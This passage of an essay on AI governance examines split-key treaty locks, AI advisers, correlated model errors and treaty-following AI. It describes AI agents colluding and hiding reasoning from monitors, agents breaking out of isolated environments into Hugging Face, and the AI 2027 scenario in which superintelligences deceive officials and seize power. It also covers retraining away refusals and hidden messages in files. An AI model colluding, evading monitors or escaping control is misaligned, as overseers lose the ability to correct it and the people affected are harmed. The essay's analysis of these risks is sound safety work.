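An adviser much weaker than the system it reviews would also cause problems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models to judge others. Each judge compared the other model's answers with its own, so it marked correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. The judges therefore underrated models more accurate than themselves. A keyholder with a weak adviser would presumably hear many objections to sound requests and might start ignoring the adviser's objections.

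The judges also accepted wrong answers that matched their own, which is the more dangerous mistake here. An adviser as capable as the locked system is useful only if its mistakes differ from that system's.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Current models make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

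Building their advisers separately might not help rivals much in avoiding this. In the 71-model set, having different developers reduced agreement by only about 2 percentage points, other things being equal, while making one model more accurate by one standard deviation increased agreement by about 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

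Some of this trend may come from faulty tests. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. We can also learn little from the studies about models that rival states train in secret on different data. Still, the direction of the trend is bad for joint control, which would need independent advisers most when the systems are most capable.

Forecasting gives a similar result without relying on multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means identical patterns of error.

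To see what this could mean for a lock, suppose each adviser misses 10 percent of harmful requests. If the correlation between their misses is r, both miss the same request with probability 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9:

| Correlation between misses | Both advisers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |

At the highest correlation, the second adviser hardly helps. Forecasting errors may be a poor guide to mistakes in reviewing code, so rivals would have to measure the correlation themselves. They could plant one flaw in each of 200 test requests and count how many each adviser missed and how many both missed. If each adviser missed 20, independent advisers would have about two misses in common, while advisers with a correlation of 0.77 would have about 16. The test would be less informative if the advisers could tell planted flaws from real ones.

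Consulting more models and following the majority doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87 percent of them chose the same wrong answer.

But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This suggests treating a single objection as a reason to investigate, even if the other advisers approve. Doing so would cause false alarms. If each of 15 advisers independently objected to 5 percent of harmless requests, 54 percent of harmless requests would draw at least one objection.

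### Advisers that work together

Besides making the same errors by accident, advisers could collude with each other or with the system under review. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had found a way to exchange messages between supposedly isolated environments. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling agents they were being monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. When researchers implicitly prompted an agent to collude, telling it that they would monitor its reasoning made it collude more, without noticeably changing how suspicious that reasoning looked. Keyholders therefore shouldn't rely on an adviser's written reasoning to judge its honesty.

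*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using separate overseer agents, much as financial markets use surveillance teams. Some would look for suspicious patterns in what agents do. Others would search messages, stored memories and instructions to software tools for hidden signals. The overseers would have no stake in the task, but they would also be AI models and might share the advisers' blind spots.

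A simpler precaution is to give each adviser the request and supporting files but no way to talk to the locked system or the other adviser. This would block direct bargaining, though the system could still hide a message in the files.

### Giving an AI its own key share

An AI keyholder could review requests at any hour and would have no family for anyone to threaten. But it would run on computers, and whoever controlled them could do things to it that no one can do to a human official.

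If A hosts the AI and can read its memory, A can copy the key share. Sealed hardware could prevent this, but A might still be able to change the AI's behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive lead in AI, points out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. A could retrain the AI to approve whatever A wanted, then let it sign with its legitimate key.

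If A could copy the AI, it could also try thousands of arguments on private copies until a copy agreed to sign, then present only the successful argument to the real keyholder. B would never learn of the failures. A wouldn't need copies if it could reset the real keyholder after each refusal, because the AI wouldn't remember the earlier attempts.

Keeping the AI's weights in sealed hardware as well, and checking their hash before each decision, would make retraining much harder. But A would still control what the AI saw, and could show it forged evidence that B had broken the agreement. A human keyholder could check by calling a colleague or visiting the site, while an AI in A's building might have only the connections that A allowed.

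The alternative to an AI keyholder is to store the key in sealed hardware that contains no AI and follows a fixed signing rule. For example, the device might sign a licence only if the training run stayed below an agreed number of operations and both sides' testers had signed the safety results. Arguments could not change what it signs, and experts from both sides could examine the whole rule. But the device would keep signing even if scientists discovered that one of the tests was worthless.

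Rivals could combine an AI with the rule by letting the AI refuse requests that satisfied the rule, but never approve requests that broke it. Retraining the AI would then remove one safeguard but wouldn't let A override the rule.

### Devices that won't sign two conflicting approvals

Aarne and Petrie would keep each state's signing key in a guarantee processor that records what it signs, to stop states from secretly extending old rules. Suppose version 7 of the rules for AI chips expires on 31 March, and all the keyholders sign a stricter version 8 to replace it. Once state A's processor had signed version 8 for April to June, it would not sign an extension of version 7 for those months, so state A couldn't keep using the old rules in a hidden data centre.

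The device would also help if an AI decided what to sign. A could make a thousand copies of the AI and get a different answer from each, but all the answers would have to go through one device that keeps one record.

If A backed up the key on a second device that kept its own record, the two devices could sign different versions. Without a backup, A would lose its vote if its device broke.

A standard method from fault-tolerant computing could solve this. A would split its key among four devices, with any three needed to sign. Since 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, any two groups of three share at least two devices. Even if A tampered with one of those, the other would not sign a conflicting version. A could also lose one device and still sign. The scheme would fail if A tampered with two devices.

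A would have a motive to tamper with the devices, and it would have the opportunity if they were on its territory. But there would be only a few devices, so B's inspectors could watch them all day, which would be far harder with thousands of AI chips. The devices also can't force A to sign, so A would keep its veto.

### The joint enforcer in AI 2027

The best-known description of a jointly built enforcer is in AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, the United States and China each have a superintelligence and a growing stock of new weapons. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both systems with a successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The two superintelligences propose the deal, then design the successor and its hardware together.

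According to a note in the scenario, such a deal might hold without trust. Each side gradually replaces its chips with ones that run the treaty-bound AI, while the other side monitors the work. If one country breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Once most of a country's infrastructure runs the new AI, that AI would hunt for any hidden data centres.

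The argument depends on engineers already knowing how to make a superintelligence follow a written specification. The authors think making one follow a treaty would then be easy, but they say this is impossible today. The protection would be weakest at the start, when a country with only 3 percent of its chips replaced would face little resistance at home. For the threat to work, a government would have to install, throughout its infrastructure, an AI that would fight it and that it could not retrain or switch off.

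In the story, the deal is a sham. Neither superintelligence has the goals its developers intended, and Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs. It waits until it faces no serious opposition, then kills almost everyone in 2030.

The officials don't notice, partly because they get their advice from the same AI systems. The AI in the scenario does ordinary lobbying extremely well, trades favours and becomes so useful that officials would hate to lose it. The scenario deliberately makes no claim that an AI could persuade anyone of anything. Older models are supposed to monitor the AI, but most are too weak and the most capable one is helping it.

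The story illustrates the danger of letting AI systems design an agreement meant to control them. It isn't evidence that a joint enforcer would fail, because the authors wrote the AI's hidden goals into the plot. They say the scenario is a prediction, not a recommendation, and that they hope it doesn't happen. In 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios.

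### The case for AI that follows treaties

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Olasunkanmi make a more modest proposal. Each state would keep its own AI agents, which would follow the state's orders except those that would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would use some of its computing time to consider whether the treaty allowed the action.

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that AI agents that refuse to break a treaty could make otherwise impossible agreements possible. States might settle for less of the intrusive monitoring that puts their secrets at risk. The agents could also keep a promise to share the benefits of AI after the leading state had lost interest, and could refuse to exploit loopholes. The treaty could set up its own body to settle disputes about its meaning.

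They say all this depends on solving several technical, legal and political problems. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether an AI can really "reflect" on a treaty and decide to refuse, as the proposal assumes. A model might also write a careful legal analysis and then act against it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers a similar idea, in which a state's AI systems would refuse to help it dominate its rivals, and finds four main difficulties:

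- Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably.
- Rivals would need proof that the known models had this property and that no secret models lacked it.
- A model could help invent a technology that the state later used for domination without any AI.
- A model that kept the rules might help build a successor that didn't.

The last problem gets worse with each generation. If each one had a 95 percent chance of passing the guarantee to the next, the chance that it survived ten steps would be about 60 percent. Models could refuse to build successors without the guarantee, but that would require goals that people couldn't easily change. Many safety researchers want people to be able to change a model's goals so that they can correct mistakes, and the same technique could also make a bad rule permanent.

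### What if the parties are AI systems?

An AI system might eventually join an agreement as a party with its own goals, instead of acting for a government. A split key would constrain it just as it constrains a state, because no one can learn anything about the key from too few shares.

AI parties might make more credible promises than governments about their future intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons to doubt a state that is about to become dominant. The state may have so much to gain from breaking its word that no penalty is large enough to deter it, and its intentions may change once it has the power. Freezing an AI's weights could reduce the second worry, whereas a government can't promise that its successors will think as it does. The essay *AGI and lock in* argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve entire minds, so the parties could restore a system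 to the version that signed the agreement.

Freezing an AI system's weights wouldn't prevent it from breaking the agreement once it became strong enough, because it could have intended to do so from the beginning. The system might also be better than a state at finding flaws in the lock, and it could run copies of itself on machines the agreement didn't cover.

Collusion seems to be the most serious difference. A 2-of-2 lock protects B because B has reasons to refuse what A wants, but two AI systems might have more in common with each other than with the people affected by their decisions. In the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese systems have different goals but agree to support each other against humans, and a lock that needed only their two signatures would have opened. Research on correlated errors can't show how likely collusion is, because models that make similar mistakes don't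 necessarily have similar goals.

For now, a shared key looks like a weaker constraint on AI parties than on states. Rivals could strengthen it by also requiring a signature from a person on each side, but those people would need advice from a source other than the two AI systems.
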